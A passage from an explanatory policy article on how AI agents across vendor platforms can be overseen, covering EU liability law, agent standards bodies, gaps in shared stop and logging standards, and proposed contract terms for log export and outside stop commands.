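The EU's new Product Liability Directive addresses harm to outsiders more directly. It covers software, including AI, placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and an injured person doesn't have to prove the manufacturer was careless. If the person presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. This gives vendors a reason to keep records that an outsider can use.

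However, the directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover a shop's losses or purely financial ones, so the double refund falls outside it. The Commission proposed a separate law to make other claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. This requirement doesn't yet apply, an agent that pays refunds probably wouldn't count as high-risk, and a vendor could meet it with a button in its own console.

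### Who writes the agent standards

Companies can also voluntarily agree on portable controls. The Agentic AI Foundation now looks after MCP. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded it in December 2025 under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software. It launched with eight top-tier members: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

No single company controls the foundation. Its board decides how to spend money and which projects to accept, while each project's maintainers decide the technical content. But five of those eight members sell agent platforms, and shops that lose money to other companies' agents have no comparable say.

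The US standards agency, NIST, depends less on vendors. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Forrester describes a related NIST paper on how companies could apply existing login and permission standards to agents, with comments due by April 2, 2026. NIST can't force companies to adopt its standards, but the government can require them in products it buys, as it does with encryption.

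| Function | Closest shared standard | What it leaves undone | Who could gain from the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A2A's "agent cards", which describe what an agent can do | A complete list of agents, with owners and permissions | Vendors that sell registries |
| Identity | Cross App Access, mainly for agents acting for employees | An identity that carries permissions and limits across platforms | Vendors with large identity systems |
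| Telemetry | OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | Stable names, and a record of which policy applied | Vendors with their own record formats |
| Policy enforcement | MCP, which gives gateways a common place to check tool calls | A policy change that every platform can carry out | Vendors that sell consoles |
| Stopping | A2A's request to cancel a task | A command to pause an agent from outside | Platform owners that fear losing customers |

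A2A's cancel request is the closest to a common stop command, but it comes from whoever assigned the task, and the agent receiving it doesn't have to succeed. The bank's service agent could ask the finance agent to drop a refund, but a console that hadn't assigned the task would have no standard way to pause the finance agent altogether.

Independent suppliers may also benefit from missing standards. A firm that has spent years building connectors to 20 platforms has an advantage over new competitors, and a free common command would erase much of it. The missing standards are therefore weak evidence of lock-in by platform owners. Forrester thinks the existing protocols differ mainly because their designers were solving different problems. It called joining the standards together "nobody's job yet", even though 92% of vendors in its February poll had put a named manager or team in charge of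 agent governance.

Standards for spending are further along, as the weak-demand explanation would predict. Forrester describes FOCUS, a common format for cloud and AI bills. In a 2026 survey of people who manage technology costs, 98% were managing AI spending, up from 63% a year earlier.

### Four contract terms

A large customer doesn't have to wait for a standard. The bank could ask each platform vendor for the following terms, though the time limits here are only illustrative:

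1. **Continuous log export.** "The vendor will send a record of every agent action, including each retry, to a tool the customer chooses within 60 seconds. Each record will carry the customer's reference number."
2. **Outside stop command.** "A tool the customer authorises can pause any of its agents within ten seconds. The vendor will report which jobs are still running, and both parties will test the command every three months."
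3. **Exportable policies.** "The customer can export its rules, permissions and approval limits at any time, with a description of how the platform applies them and a sample of past decisions."
4. **Notice of interface changes.** "The vendor will give 180 days' notice before restricting an interface that these terms depend on, and will provide a working substitute for the last 90. In a security emergency it may act at once, but must explain why and restore equivalent access."

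The bank could use the past decisions covered by the third term to check a translated rule. If platform B refused 40 of 1,000 sampled refund requests, the new platform should refuse the same 40. The fourth term would have helped companies whose tools SAP blocked six weeks after publishing its policy.

Small customers can't usually negotiate like this, but governments can. An American budget office memo from April 2025 tells federal agencies that buy AI to avoid depending on one vendor, partly through data portability and interoperability. This guidance supports the first and third terms more clearly than the second. The CMA also plans to work with the British government on competition in cloud procurement.

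Government pressure has already improved access to logs. In 2023 Chinese hackers read emails at the US State Department, which noticed because it paid for a Microsoft plan with detailed logs. Victims on cheaper plans didn't have those records. After criticism from officials and security experts, Microsoft announced within days of disclosing the attack that it would give more customers detailed logs at no extra cost. Microsoft had already built the logging feature, though, while a vendor that hasn't built an outside stop command would need more time and money to offer one.

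### What forced access could cost

Every outside stop command gives attackers another target. An attacker who broke into one supplier could deliberately cause the kind of mass pause that a faulty console might cause by accident. Limiting outside tools to pausing agents would reduce the damage, and each bank could keep the power to cancel the supplier's access immediately. Requiring certification for such a powerful command is reasonable, but the vendor shouldn't choose who hears appeals.

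A law could also fix an interface too early. If regulators had required OpenTelemetry's AI field names in early 2025, the law would now bind vendors to a name that the project has since replaced. The Android decision avoids this by specifying what rival assistants must be able to do and leaving most of the technical design to Google. The disadvantage, Wolters Kluwer points out, is that regulators and rivals have to investigate whether a promise of equal results is kept, whereas they can easily test a published interface. For a stop command, a regulator could require an easily measured result, such as pausing an agent within ten seconds, and publish each platform's test results.

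Any such duty would take a larger share of a small vendor's revenue. If supporting an outside stop command cost $500,000 a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a vendor with sales of $1 billion and 10% for one with sales of $5 million. Forcing both to provide it could drive out the challengers that competition depends on. The DMA avoids this by applying only to gatekeepers. The Data Act covers vendors of every size, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed exempting smaller providers from most of its switching rules for contracts signed before the rules took effect. A log feed costs less to run than a stop command and is less dangerous, so the case for requiring it from every vendor is stronger.
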